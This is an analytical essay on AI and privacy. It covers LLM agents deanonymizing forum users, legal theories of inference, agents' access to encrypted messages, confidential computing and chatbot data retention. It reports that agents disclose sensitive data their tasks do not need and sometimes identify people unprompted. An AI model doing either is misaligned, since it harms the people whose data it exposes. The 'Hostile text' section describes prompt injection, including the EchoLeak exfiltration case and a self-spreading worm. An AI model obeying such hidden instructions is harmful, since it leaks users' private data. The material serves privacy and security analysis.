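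Researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the profiles. An AI agent with web access then named 226 of the users correctly. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for nearly all the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

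In a second experiment, Lermen and colleagues started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They set the system to answer only when it was very confident, so that 99% of its matches were correct. It still found 45.1% of the people, while an older statistical method found 0.1% at the same precision.

That older method was designed to match film ratings, and it does much better on them. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. When the clues were sparsest, the agents identified 79.2% of people and a classical method identified 56.0%. Language models have therefore made the most difference with ordinary writing, which older methods could hardly use.

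The Hacker News results exaggerate the risk to most people. Lermen and colleagues say that these profiles are much easier to identify than typical pseudonymous accounts, since people who link to their LinkedIn pages may not care much about anonymity. In a harder test, the researchers split each Reddit user's film discussions into two sets and tried to match the sets. They matched only 2.8% of users at 99% precision. Users who had written more were easier to match. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

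In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to identify the people in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names. For 43 of them, or 3.4%, repeated attempts produced the same person, but nobody has confirmed these matches. Wen and Li therefore used a language model to write 822 artificial interviews, based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best AI agents identified 47% to 48% of these people. Actors were the hardest to identify. Professors were the easiest, because their research topics and employers are distinctive and easy to look up.

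Three of the models could name 15% to 28% of these people from training alone, without searching the web. Private training might reduce that share, but it would not stop an agent from finding names on web pages.

### When most accounts have no match

Every account in the Hacker News test belonged to someone the agent could in principle find. On a real forum, many users may have left no trace elsewhere that would give them away. Suppose someone runs the agent on 1,000 accounts, of which only 100 can be found. Suppose also that it finds 67% of those, as in the test, and names the wrong person for 7.4% of all accounts (25 out of 338):

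- correct identifications: 0.67 × 100 = 67
- wrong identifications: 0.074 × 1,000 = 74

About half the names, 74 out of 141, would be wrong.

The 7.4% is an assumption, because the test included no accounts without a match. For such an account, an agent might find no good match and give no name, or it might name a stranger who fits fairly well. Lermen and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about ordinary profiles than about those in their tests.

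An attacker can also accept only the names that an agent marks as high-confidence. In Wen and Li's tests, 18% to 45% of all the names suggested by the six strongest agents were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the high-confidence ones. However, every interview in these tests had a match.

Lermen and colleagues go further and estimate that one of their systems could find 9% of matchable users at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. Their data are too limited to support this. To reach that precision, the system could make only about one false match per million accounts, and they tested it on only about 5,000 accounts that had no match. Even if it made no false matches in that test, its true error rate could be hundreds per million. The estimate is more believable for a forum where one account in ten has a match.

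Wrong identifications cause harm too. If an agent attributes Ines's post to another woman, that woman may have trouble with an insurer over a cancer she never had, without knowing why.

### Why individual consent is not enough

People can give meaningful consent only if they have some idea of what they are revealing. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 people in the United States to judge what a model could infer from short texts. The participants did only slightly better than chance.

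In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum describe a problem that better information would not solve. When a few people disclose a fact about themselves, this can reveal the same fact about many others. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority". One of their examples is the retailer Target, which had a registry where expectant parents could list the gifts they wanted. Target studied what the women on the registry bought, learned to recognize the shopping habits of pregnant customers, and could then pick out other pregnant women who had told it nothing.

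Ines could refuse every request for her data and still be just as exposed if enough other cancer survivors shared theirs. Differential privacy is designed so that her refusal would make almost no difference to the result.

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that privacy law mostly deals with "vertical" relations, between a person and the company that collects her data. But data are valuable largely because of "horizontal" relations, between people who have something in common. What one survivor reveals affects how companies treat other survivors. Neither consent nor a right to sell one's data gives them a say, so Viljoen wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data are legitimate.

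This would allow uses that benefit a group, such as research on relapses, even if some members objected. But a majority may approve a use that a minority has good reason to fear. Someone would also have to decide who speaks for cancer survivors, who may disagree among themselves.

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) proposes a narrower remedy, regulating what organizations do with inferences. It would cover "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before relying on such an inference, an organization would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate enough. The person affected could then challenge the inference.

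An insurer would struggle to justify inferring cancer from a gap in Ines's career if the law allows her not to declare the disease. It would struggle even more to justify an identification method that is wrong half the time. Neither objection depends on what Ines or anyone else consented to. However, the right would do little to stop a stalker or a foreign government, and Ines could only use it if she found out that someone had drawn an inference about her.

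### Harm from steps that each look lawful

KC and colleagues' insurance case, in which Ines's conversation with a chatbot ends up raising her premium, shows how hard it can be to find out. The case depends on every step being lawful, but each one is open to challenge:

1. **The chatbot stores what she said.** The GDPR gives health data extra protection, and companies often need explicit consent to use them. Turning on a general memory feature may not be explicit enough.
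2. **The chatbot uses it for the form.** KC and colleagues reject the objection that this already violates purpose limitation, because the company's stated purpose is so broad. But the GDPR requires a specified purpose, and a regulator might find "personalised assistance" too vague.
3. **The insurer's software raises the price.** KC and colleagues concede that a law protecting cancer survivors might also cover indirect signs of the disease. They also note that an inference which indirectly reveals someone's health can itself count as health data. If the software makes one, the insurer needs a legal ground for it.

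So the case works only if regulators and courts read the rules in the companies' favor at every step. KC and colleagues have a stronger fallback, arguing that even if one step is unlawful, nobody would notice by examining that step alone. The chatbot company assesses whether its stored notes are secure, while the insurer assesses whether its software treats the answers it receives accurately and without bias. The two companies have no common purpose, so the law does not make them jointly responsible. If Ines asks for an explanation, the insurer can point to the words she submitted.

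(An appendix to the same paper describes another version, in which the insurer's system can reach the chatbot's memory directly. That is easier for the law to deal with, because the access itself would need a legal basis.)

Keeping notes about illness out of insurance forms would prevent the harm, and so would having the insurer's software ignore hints about health. The insurer's predictions might become less accurate, but lawmakers accept that loss when they let survivors keep their diagnosis private. However, neither company has much reason to act unless someone makes it responsible for the result.

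### Rewriting the text

People can try to remove the clues before they post. Wen and Li compared several ways of doing this on 143 of their artificial interviews. They chose interviews that at least one model had already identified, so the starting rate is high. The table gives averages over 12 model setups.

| Protection | People identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar identifiers | 62.0% |
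| Masking and paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Deleting passages that a specially trained model flags as revealing | 35.1% |
| Replacing revealing details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Instructing the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Masking is standard practice, but it misses ordinary phrases that are revealing in combination, such as mentions of a job, a project and a time period. An attacker can also try several models, and after masking, at least one still named the right person in 85.3% of the interviews. False details worked better, although some models detected the contradictions and classified them as transcription errors.

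Rewriting text also makes it harder to guess attributes. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, had a language model find and rewrite the most revealing words, which cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to 27%. When they also added a string of text that makes a model refuse to answer, the accuracy of several open models fell below 5%. But they needed access to a model's internals to find such a string, which rules out closed models like GPT-4o, and an attacker who notices the string can probably delete it.

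Some attributes are harder to hide than others. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, tried to remove clues that a writer does not need to make their point. On Reddit-style text, a model's accuracy fell from 59% to 10% for location, but only from 89% to 73% for gender, and it did not fall at all for income. Overall, the model could still guess about 35% of the attributes, down from 65%. (For gender, one would expect about 50% from guessing alone.)

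The rewritten texts scored well on readability and on keeping their meaning, so many posts lose fairly little when they are protected this way. A post loses more when the revealing detail is its point, as in Ines's account, which other patients read because it describes her symptoms and treatment. Rewriting also can't protect a post that companies copied years ago.

### Refusals and limits on access

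AI companies can train their models to refuse to profile or identify people, but in 2023 they had hardly begun to do so. Staab and colleagues found that models from OpenAI and Meta refused none of their requests to profile people from their comments, while Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Other sensitive topics in the comments seemed to trigger some of Google's refusals.

Newer models can do much better. When Wen and Li told models not to identify anyone, GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name, but some weaker models mostly ignored the instruction. Refusing to give a name may not be enough, either. In 37% of the cases where a model named nobody, the person's name had appeared in its search results. In 58%, the model still described the person, sometimes in enough detail for a reader to find them.

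An attacker would not include such an instruction, so the company that runs the model has to build in the refusal. Nobody can enforce that refusal once people can download the model, and two of Wen and Li's most successful agents used downloadable models. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic even about models that companies control, because an attacker can divide the work into requests that look harmless, such as summarizing a profile. Ko and colleagues found that agents sometimes connected records to a named person when nobody had asked them to. A filter for suspicious requests would miss these cases.

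Forums and social networks can make posts harder to collect in bulk. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how much data each user can request, detecting automated copying and restricting large exports. At $1 to $4 per attempt, trying to identify a million users would cost millions of dollars, and such limits would add expense and delay. These limits would hardly affect someone who wants to identify one person and can read her posts like any other visitor. They would also hinder the researchers and search engines that Solove and Hartzog want to protect, and they would not remove existing copies.

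These defenses work best against careless or large-scale profiling. A determined person with a downloaded model and a particular target can get around most of them.

### Reading well and inferring well

Making models worse at inference would be a more complete solution, but it would also make them worse at reading. In Staab and colleagues' tests, the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 guessed 51% of personal attributes correctly and the largest 66%. The same knowledge of hook turns lets a model explain the rule to a tourist and work out where someone complaining about it lives. Yan and colleagues conclude that developers cannot weaken a model's reasoning to protect privacy without making it less useful.

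Many of these inferences are what users want from the service. Ines asks about the pain in her side because she wants the chatbot to consider illnesses she has not named. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) treats inference as both central to personalization and a privacy risk. A chatbot that could not tell a worried patient from a medical student would give worse answers to both.

The ability to infer is therefore built into a general-purpose model, but most of the violations also require someone to use the model to find out about a particular person, or a company to keep the model's conclusions and use them for another purpose. A chatbot can work out that Ines is probably over 50, adjust its answer, and discard the guess when the conversation ends. Adding the guess to an advertising profile is a separate decision, which the company could reverse without making the chatbot any worse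 at answering her.

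## Must AI assistants and agents read private data in the clear?

A chatbot uses what people give it, while an agent also fetches data from someone's mail, calendar, files and messages, and then acts on it. Meredith Whittaker thinks this threatens private communication in general. Whether she is right depends on how much an agent has to read, and on who else can read the data while the agent works.

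### An agent inside the phone

Signal encrypts messages end to end, so the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt them but Signal's servers cannot. The recipient's phone has to decrypt a message to display it, and an agent built into the phone's operating system can read it at that point, even though the encryption still protects the message from interception in transit.

Whittaker usually illustrates the argument with an everyday task. In a March 2025 talk, the example was an agent that finds a concert, buys tickets, updates the calendar and texts friends. According to a press report quoted by Axbom (2025), Whittaker said the agent would need "something that looks like root permission", the highest level of access on a computer, and would read each database "probably in the clear, because there's no model to do that encrypted". In a January 2026 interview on Dailymotion, Whittaker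 used the example of a birthday party. Whittaker added that the agent gathers everything in its context window, the text a model works from, so an attacker who hijacks the agent does not have to break Signal's encryption.

Whittaker and Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's vice president of strategy, gave the fullest version of this argument in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a December 2025 conference talk. According to the transcript in Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*, Whittaker argued that agents need access to people's data to work, and work better the more they get. She also argued that agency conflicts with consent, because booking a trip from Paris to Berlin could take hundreds of requests to other software, and a system that stops each time to ask permission is "just not an agent".

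Both arguments are right about the extremes, but many designs fall between them. An agent could make most of those requests on its own and ask the user only before it spends money or sends a message. And we can't infer how much data a given errand needs from the fact that more data helps.

### What an evening out requires

Suppose Ines asks an agent to book concert tickets for herself and two friends. In *Rob's Notes 23*, Leathern says such an agent must be able to read browser cookies, unlock a password manager, search emails for confirmation codes and edit a calendar. The table compares what each step needs with what an agent can read with general access to the app.

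| Step | What the step needs | What general access exposes | When the need ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a concert | Her city, taste and price limit | Browsing history and logged-in accounts | When she picks one |
| Check the date | Whether she is free that evening | Every appointment, including hospital visits | When the date is settled |
| Pay | One payment up to a fixed sum | Card details and stored passwords | After the payment |
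| Confirm | One code or email from the seller | The whole mailbox | Within minutes |
| Invite friends | Two contacts and their replies | All contacts and years of messages | When both have replied |

The task needs most of this access only briefly, but Leathern describes the permissions that agents require as "sweeping, continuous". Narrower permissions are technically simple. A calendar can show whether a time is free or busy without naming the appointment, a bank can issue a card number that works once, and a messaging app could let the agent write to two people and see only their replies. However, each app's maker would have to build such a connection. An agent that reads the screen and clicks like a person can use any app without its maker's help, which probably explains much of the appeal of broad access.

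Some errands do require a lot of private data. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* describes a hypothetical agent that renews a driver's license. If the applicant wants a disability placard and a reduced fee, the agent needs medical records and bank statements, and must keep that data while moving between apps. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has predicted that Copilot will do people's Christmas shopping by following family group chats to learn who wants what. The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* reports that Whittaker called this "a kind of a backdoor". Copilot would have to read the chats to choose presents this way, but the shopper could ask each relative for a list instead.

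The relatives have not agreed to any of this. If Ines's sister mentions a pregnancy in the family chat, she has told her family, and Ines cannot consent on her behalf to an agent using the news. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages* similarly argues that pasting messages into a chatbot does not break end-to-end encryption but may betray the sender's trust.

### Microsoft Recall

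Recall, a Windows feature that lets people search for anything that has been on their screen, was criticized and then redesigned. Tiwari described this process in the same talk. His is a critic's account, since Signal was among the feature's opponents.

In the first design, announced in 2024, Recall took a screenshot every few seconds. The computer's own chip extracted the text and stored it in a database. A user could ask for the Korean restaurant Alice had mentioned and see the screenshot in which she named it. According to Learning Library's transcript, the database also recorded how long people spent in each application. It had an empty table that seemed designed to sort the contents by topics such as medicine, finance and travel.

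Microsoft's Recall ran entirely on the user's computer, but its database held readable copies of messages that Signal had encrypted, and malicious software could steal them. After security experts protested, Microsoft delayed the launch until 2025. It made Recall opt-in, required a face or fingerprint check, and moved the database into a protected part of the system.

Tiwari conceded that the redesign makes the data almost impossible to get from an encrypted computer that is switched off. But he said malware can still extract the data easily once the user has logged in and turned Recall on. Signal therefore blocks Recall by marking its own window as protected video, the method Netflix uses to stop people from recording films. This also prevents users from sharing the window in a video call and interferes with the screen readers that blind people use.

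Unprotected storage was an implementation failure, and Microsoft largely fixed it while keeping the search. Recall needs the archive itself, however, because it cannot find a restaurant the user saw last month without a record of last month's screens. Microsoft could leave out particular apps or delete old screenshots sooner, but Recall would then find less.

### Running the model on the device

If the model runs on Ines's phone, her data doesn't have to go to any company. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg calls this the baseline for anyone who wants AI in a private chat. It is also the only arrangement that clearly fits end-to-end encryption, because the phone is one of the "ends".

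Data kept on the device can still be exposed, as Recall shows. Malware, a thief or the police may get into the phone, and an agent that gathers everything in one place makes the data easier for them to find. On-device models are also weaker. Whittaker said in the December talk that the most capable models are too large for personal devices, and that agents usually combine several models. Small models have improved since, but large ones have too, so an agent restricted to the phone will handle fewer tasks.

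People can't always tell whether an assistant is processing their data on their device or on a server. Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, answers some requests on the phone and sends others to servers without showing which, according to *iOS 27.2 的 Siri AI 排除 App 設定* (2026), a news digest from the anoni.net community. The digest adds that Samsung lets users restrict its AI features to the device, and that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wants Apple to do the same. With such a setting, Ines would get worse answers to some questions, but she could be certain that her messages stay on her phone.

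### Servers that their operators cannot read

Most data in the cloud are readable by whoever runs the servers, because ordinary computing requires it. Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains how confidential computing changes this by separating the company that runs a chip from the one that secures it. A typical system works like this:

1. The server's processor sets aside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment. The server's own operating system and administrators are not supposed to be able to look inside.
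2. The processor signs a statement of exactly which software is running in the area.
3. Ines's phone compares the statement with a public list of approved software. If it doesn't match, the phone sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts her request so that only the sealed area can decrypt it.
5. The model computes the answer there, encrypts it for her phone, and the system discards the request.

The model still reads her words in the clear, but the company does not. Whittaker's remark that "there's no model" for doing this encrypted is therefore true of the computation but misleading about who can see the data. Apple had already announced such a system in 2024, promising in *Private Cloud Compute* to use personal data only to answer the request, keep nothing afterward, and make the data unavailable even to its own staff.

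Several products now work this way. On June 8, 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers, the first outside Apple's own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the same requirements apply to the new hardware, including that outside researchers can check Apple's promises. The new Siri runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini model, according to *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026). In July, InfoQ (2026) described the expansion as a preview that would grow over the summer while Apple's own servers kept running. Google has a similar service called Private AI Compute, and Meta's WhatsApp uses one called Private Processing for a private chat with Meta's AI. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) reports that this chat handles only text so far, and that Meta has also announced Side Chat, a feature for getting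 private help inside an existing conversation.

How far to trust these systems is disputed. ACLU of Oregon notes that they must guarantee three things at once: nobody can copy the data off the machine, the software is what the user expects, and the user's device can verify both remotely. Before WhatsApp launched Private Inference, the security firm Trail of Bits found several flaws that broke the privacy guarantee, and Meta patched them all. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that every input the system fails to measure or check can become another vulnerability. These findings are some evidence both that the systems are fragile and that audits work.

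The hardware has weaknesses too. Researchers have repeatedly published attacks on these sealed areas. Some of the attacks require physical access to the server, which a distant hacker seldom has but which the operator, whom the system is supposed to keep out, does have. The ACLU article that dkg summarizes concludes that the protection is weakest against a company as powerful as Meta. Researchers writing for Tech Policy Press similarly find that trusted hardware provides less confidentiality than end-to-end encryption.

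Still, the realistic alternative for most people is a chatbot whose operator keeps readable copies of their conversations. A system whose operator could read them only by tampering with its own servers, and risking discovery by outside researchers, is a large improvement. But it could protect a journalist's sources less well than Signal, which they rely on now.

In her November 2026 post, Whittaker also objects that confidential computing leaves operating system companies to decide how much privacy people get. Nor does it limit what an agent does with the data afterward. If the agent mentions Ines's hospital appointment in a message to the concert hall, the box office learns about it, even though the sealed server prevented Apple from seeing it.

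Barczentewicz notes in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* that Meta's design makes it harder for the company to personalize advertising and for its staff to review conversations flagged by a safety system. He thinks both sacrifices are right. Constantin reports that Moxie Marlinspike, whose chatbot Confer keeps conversations from its operator, told an interviewer that the big AI companies could offer a private service too. To catch misuse, he would have specialized models monitor the general ones for bad tendencies instead of having companies score what users write. That might catch a model that misbehaves on its own, but it seems less suited to catching a person who asks a compliant model for help with a crime.

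### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware, because it lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If E(x) is the encrypted form of x, the server can combine E(3) and E(4) into something that decrypts to 7, without access to any of the three numbers. A language model uses additions, multiplications and some simple functions that those two operations can approximate, so in principle a server could answer Ines's question while only she could read the question or the answer.

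NYU DETAIL's *AI Assistants* says this approach offers the same level of confidentiality as end-to-end encryption but is far from practical for AI. Each encrypted operation takes much more computing than an ordinary one, and a large model performs billions of operations for every word. For now, the technique suits small calculations. An agent also has to act eventually, which means sending the box office an order it can read.

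### Hostile text

All these methods protect data from unauthorized people, but they do not help if the agent itself gives the data away. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, for example in white letters on a white web page. A language model receives its user's request and the page as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from information. It may therefore follow the attacker's instructions with the user's permissions.

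In the case known as EchoLeak, an attacker only had to send an email containing hidden instructions. If the victim later asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarize their unread mail, Copilot would read the instructions, which could make it send private data to an outside server, even if the victim never opened the email. Researchers have also built a demonstration "worm" whose instructions tell each infected assistant to pass them on to other mailboxes. Companies patch such vulnerabilities as they appear, but Tiwari said the leading AI labs admit they have no complete remedy, because the weakness comes from how language models work.

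Broad access makes this much worse. An agent that reads web pages but has no access to Ines's private data cannot leak it, but if the agent can also read her mailbox and send messages, one malicious page may be enough to cause a leak. A developer can separate the jobs, so that the part of the agent that searches for concerts cannot open her mail, and the part that handles her mail can write only to people she has approved. Whittaker accepts that an agent restricted to email in a closed environment would be safer, but objects that it is no longer the all-purpose butler that companies advertise. Removing the privacy risk of an all-purpose agent therefore means, at the least, giving up some of its functions.

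Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging*, quotes Whittaker as saying that an agent's access to Signal "nullifies our reason for being". Prompt injection is the best support for a claim this strong, because an agent that reads a stranger's email may follow instructions hidden in it. Phones have long had software that could read the screen, such as screen readers, but that software did not act on instructions in the text it read.

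### Do agents share only what the task needs?

An agent can also leak private data without an attacker. In the talk *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents*, Chaudhuri (2025) presented AgentDAM, a test of data minimization. It gives an agent an ordinary task and sensitive information the task does not require, then checks whether the agent uses that information. Agents used the information, and a standing instruction to protect privacy was ineffective.

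This shows that a developer should not rely on an agent's discretion, but it may not describe current models well. In Wen and Li's identification tests, some of the strongest 2026 models did follow such an instruction. However, in a second test, WASP, agents often began to follow an attacker's instructions but lacked the skill to finish. Chaudhuri calls this "security by incompetence", and this protection fades as agents improve.

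Even a rare mistake matters over a long task. If an agent discloses something unnecessary with probability q at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one leak in n steps is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 1%, the chance of at least one leak is 26% over 30 steps and 87% over 200. Real agents will differ, since most steps involve nothing sensitive and one careless step may lead to another. But the formula shows why limiting what an agent can read protects privacy better than instructing it to be careful. An agent cannot pass on a hospital appointment if the calendar entry it can read contains only the word "busy".

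A memory feature extends the problem from one task to all later ones, as in KC and colleagues' hypothetical insurance case. An agent with a memory could cause the same harm using information Ines never typed, such as a diagnosis from a letter in her mailbox. She might not know the agent had remembered it.

### Who sets the limits

The controls on current phones show how much of agents' access depends on default settings. *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026) found Siri AI, which arrived in September 2026, more useful than its predecessor "at the cost of deeper access". Users had to find several switches to keep it out of a single app, and it could still read that app on the screen when asked unless they turned Siri AI off. In October, Apple added a single list of excluded apps that also covers the screen, which *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*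 (Klosowski, 2026) notes was one of the EFF's demands. If a user excludes the Messages app, for example, Siri can no longer read texts aloud, answer them or identify anything on that app's screen, but it can still use other apps. Apple needed only about six weeks to add the list, so the earlier lack of control was an implementation failure.

The same update widened Siri's access. According to the Chinese-language digest, it can now draw on browsing history, voice messages, photos attached to messages and the names of people invited to calendar events, and it can retain past conversations. People who already used Siri AI got the extra sources with the update. (iPhone and iPad users in the EU and mainland China cannot use Siri AI at all, as *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026) points out.)

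On Android, Google's Gemini asks before it connects to an app, which is a better default. But once the user turns on a setting called Device Assistance, Gemini can read notifications, including those that show Signal messages. Basic functions such as timers need the same setting, so the EFF suspects that most people have it on. Setting a timer does not require reading messages, so Google could put the two functions under separate settings.

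Signal's November update hides the app's contents from Siri AI and from Android assistants that it detects. Klosowski (2026) welcomed the update in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*. The method is crude because it blocks screenshots, and by default people can no longer take screenshots of their own conversations. Whittaker admits that it is also incomplete. Agents might still find Signal's data in the phone's files, and Signal could not introduce the block on Macs without damaging the app too much.

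Whittaker asks the operating system companies for better documentation and a simple way to opt an app out of all AI access. In the December talk, she proposed that agents stay out of every app whose developer has not opted in. EFF would leave the choice to users, who would have to opt in before system-level AI could read their encrypted conversations. If each user decides, one careless person exposes everyone in Ines's group of friends, whereas a rule set by the developer protects them all. But the developer's rule overrules a blind user who wants an assistant to describe the screen. Signal's own block falls in between, since it is on by default but people who want to take screenshots can turn it off.

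To book the concert, the agent has to read a few facts in the clear: the free evening, the payment and the friends' replies. Keeping those facts from the company that runs the model requires either a weaker model on the phone or specialized servers that rule out some advertising and safety checks. Apple and Meta already accept such drawbacks for some of their services. By default, the agent also gets access to the rest of the mailbox and old messages, and permissions that outlast the evening, but it could book the concert without them.

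Whittaker's argument is much stronger against an agent meant to handle any task at any time. Nobody can list in advance what such an agent will need, so any limit on its access also limits what it can do. She doubts that anyone can build one that respects privacy and stays under the user's control, and she is probably right for now, because prompt injection is unsolved. Most of the advertised errands, including hers, don't need an agent like that.

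## How much of what chatbot companies collect does the service need?

When Ines asks a chatbot about the pain in her side, the model needs her question, the earlier messages in the conversation and perhaps some notes from its memory feature, but only while it computes the answer. OpenAI already works this way for some business customers under "zero data retention" agreements. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company never stores what those customers send or what its models reply.

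Most people also want to reread old conversations, so someone has to keep a copy. The copy could be stored on the user's device, or on a server in a form only the user can decrypt. Chatbot companies usually keep copies they can read instead. They train new models on many of them and pay people to read some. OpenAI also uses them to choose advertisements. Ines's answer today doesn't depend on any of this, though her answers next year might.

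### Defaults, opt-outs and retention

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the terms of six US companies. In May 2025, the Stanford researchers collected 28 documents by starting from each company's main privacy policy, following the links, and opening accounts to see which notices a new user gets. They labeled the relevant passages by hand, with categories based mainly on California's consumer privacy law, and checked one another's work. They considered language models too unreliable for the labeling.

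The table combines their findings with more recent terms from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. It covers only consumer accounts.

| Company and date of terms | Trains on chats by default | Opt-out | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Yes | Yes, for new chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
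| Anthropic, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Five years, or 30 days for users who opt out |
| Google, May 2025 | Yes | Unclear | 18 months, or 3 or 36 if the user prefers |
| Meta, May 2025 | Yes | No clear route | As long as Meta considers necessary |
| Microsoft, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | For a limited time |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Apparently | Not specified | Indefinitely |

King and colleagues conclude that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon. Its privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot that the company may keep interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". They also contradict themselves about Google, because they report in their discussion that they found no clear way to opt out but list one in their summary table. Privacy policies also describe what companies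 reserve the right to do, which may be more than they actually do.

The policies differ most on children. In 2025, Anthropic accepted no users under 18, Microsoft did not train on minors' chats, and Google did so only if the minor opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 and described no separate treatment for them, so King and colleagues infer that these companies probably trained on teenagers' chats by default. OpenAI now lets parents control whether it trains on their teenager's chats if the two accounts are linked.

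The retention period determines how much a hacker or a court could obtain. If Ines deletes nothing,

chats held = chats per day × days kept.

A user who has one chat a day would have 30 chats stored under a 30-day limit, about 550 under an 18-month limit and about 1,800 under a five-year limit. ChatGPT has no limit, so the number grows for as long as she uses it.

Deleting a chat also removes less than Ines might expect. OpenAI schedules the copy in her account for deletion within 30 days. But if she allowed training, OpenAI may already have made a separate copy that isn't linked to her name or account, and it does not have to delete that copy, according to the privacy policy quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. A description of an unusual cancer could still identify her. Even after she opts out of training, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if she clicks the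 thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer.

### Would chatbots get worse without the data?

Companies mainly justify training on chats by saying it improves their products. OpenAI says this training makes models more accurate, more capable and safer. Microsoft adds that varied conversations help its models serve regional languages and cultures.

People who opt out of training don't get a worse chatbot. BYU, a university in Utah, tells ChatGPT users that turning off training will not change their experience. This and OpenAI's exemption for business customers show that ChatGPT can answer people without training on their own conversations. OpenAI may still need some users' conversations, though, because all these customers use models it has improved with other people's chats.

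Anthropic's history is better evidence. Until September 2025, it trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly agreed, and its models were still among the best available. Its decision to change the default suggests it expected a worthwhile improvement, though it may just have wanted to keep up with OpenAI, its main rival, which already had such data. Apple is a weaker example. King and colleagues note that it doesn't train its models on users' data, but the new Siri runs on a model from Google.

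King and colleagues recommend that companies ask before training on anyone's chats. Most people never change a default, so this would greatly reduce the amount of data, though perhaps not by enough to harm the models. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, and if 5% agreed, OpenAI would still have the conversations of 45 million people. The larger problem may be that volunteers differ from everyone else. People with embarrassing medical questions would probably be less willing to share them, and a model might then handle such questions less well.

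The current wording makes refusal harder than it needs to be. OpenAI labels the switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues consider an attempt to make people feel guilty about turning it off. Neutral wording could make ChatGPT's answers worse only by giving OpenAI less data.

### The people who read the chats

In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractors can see whole conversations but not usernames. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user appears above the prompt and sometimes includes clues to where the person lives.

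The work has a reasonable purpose. Internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter people less and to stop presenting itself as human. In lawsuits, plaintiffs blame an earlier model's flattery for several suicides. Contractors would find it hard to tell whether a reply is flattering without reading what it responds to, and the memory summary may help explain why the model answered as it did.

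OpenAI could ask people to volunteer their conversations for review, or pay testers to write them. But testers who know that a stranger will read their messages may not write like someone in distress at night, so the ratings would be less useful for the cases that matter most. Ending human review of real conversations would therefore remove a privacy violation but lose some of what the service needs. OpenAI could still reduce the violation by having contractors review only conversations whose users have agreed.

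OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it admits that sensitive details can get through and that its filter can miss unusual identifiers. The filter would also have trouble with Ines's question, because the medical details that make her identifiable are the ones a reviewer needs to judge the answer.

Other companies use human reviewers too. Anthropic told reporters that it does so for users who turn the setting on, after removing account identifiers. Google warns Gemini users not to enter anything confidential that they would not want a reviewer to see, but that advice is hard to follow for someone with a medical question. Contractors for Meta told journalists that they regularly saw identifying information about users, and the journalists identified at least one person from the chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what contractors see, but that some working on personalization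 may see certain personal information.

The lack of clear notice is easier to fix than the review itself. When Cox asked where OpenAI tells users that humans may read their chats, the company did not answer, and pointed to a help page only after the article appeared. King and colleagues had found human review mentioned in OpenAI's documents a year earlier, so it was not secret, but few people would have found it. One sentence above the text box would be enough, and the chatbot would work as before. People might tell the chatbot less, which gives OpenAI a reason not to add the sentence.

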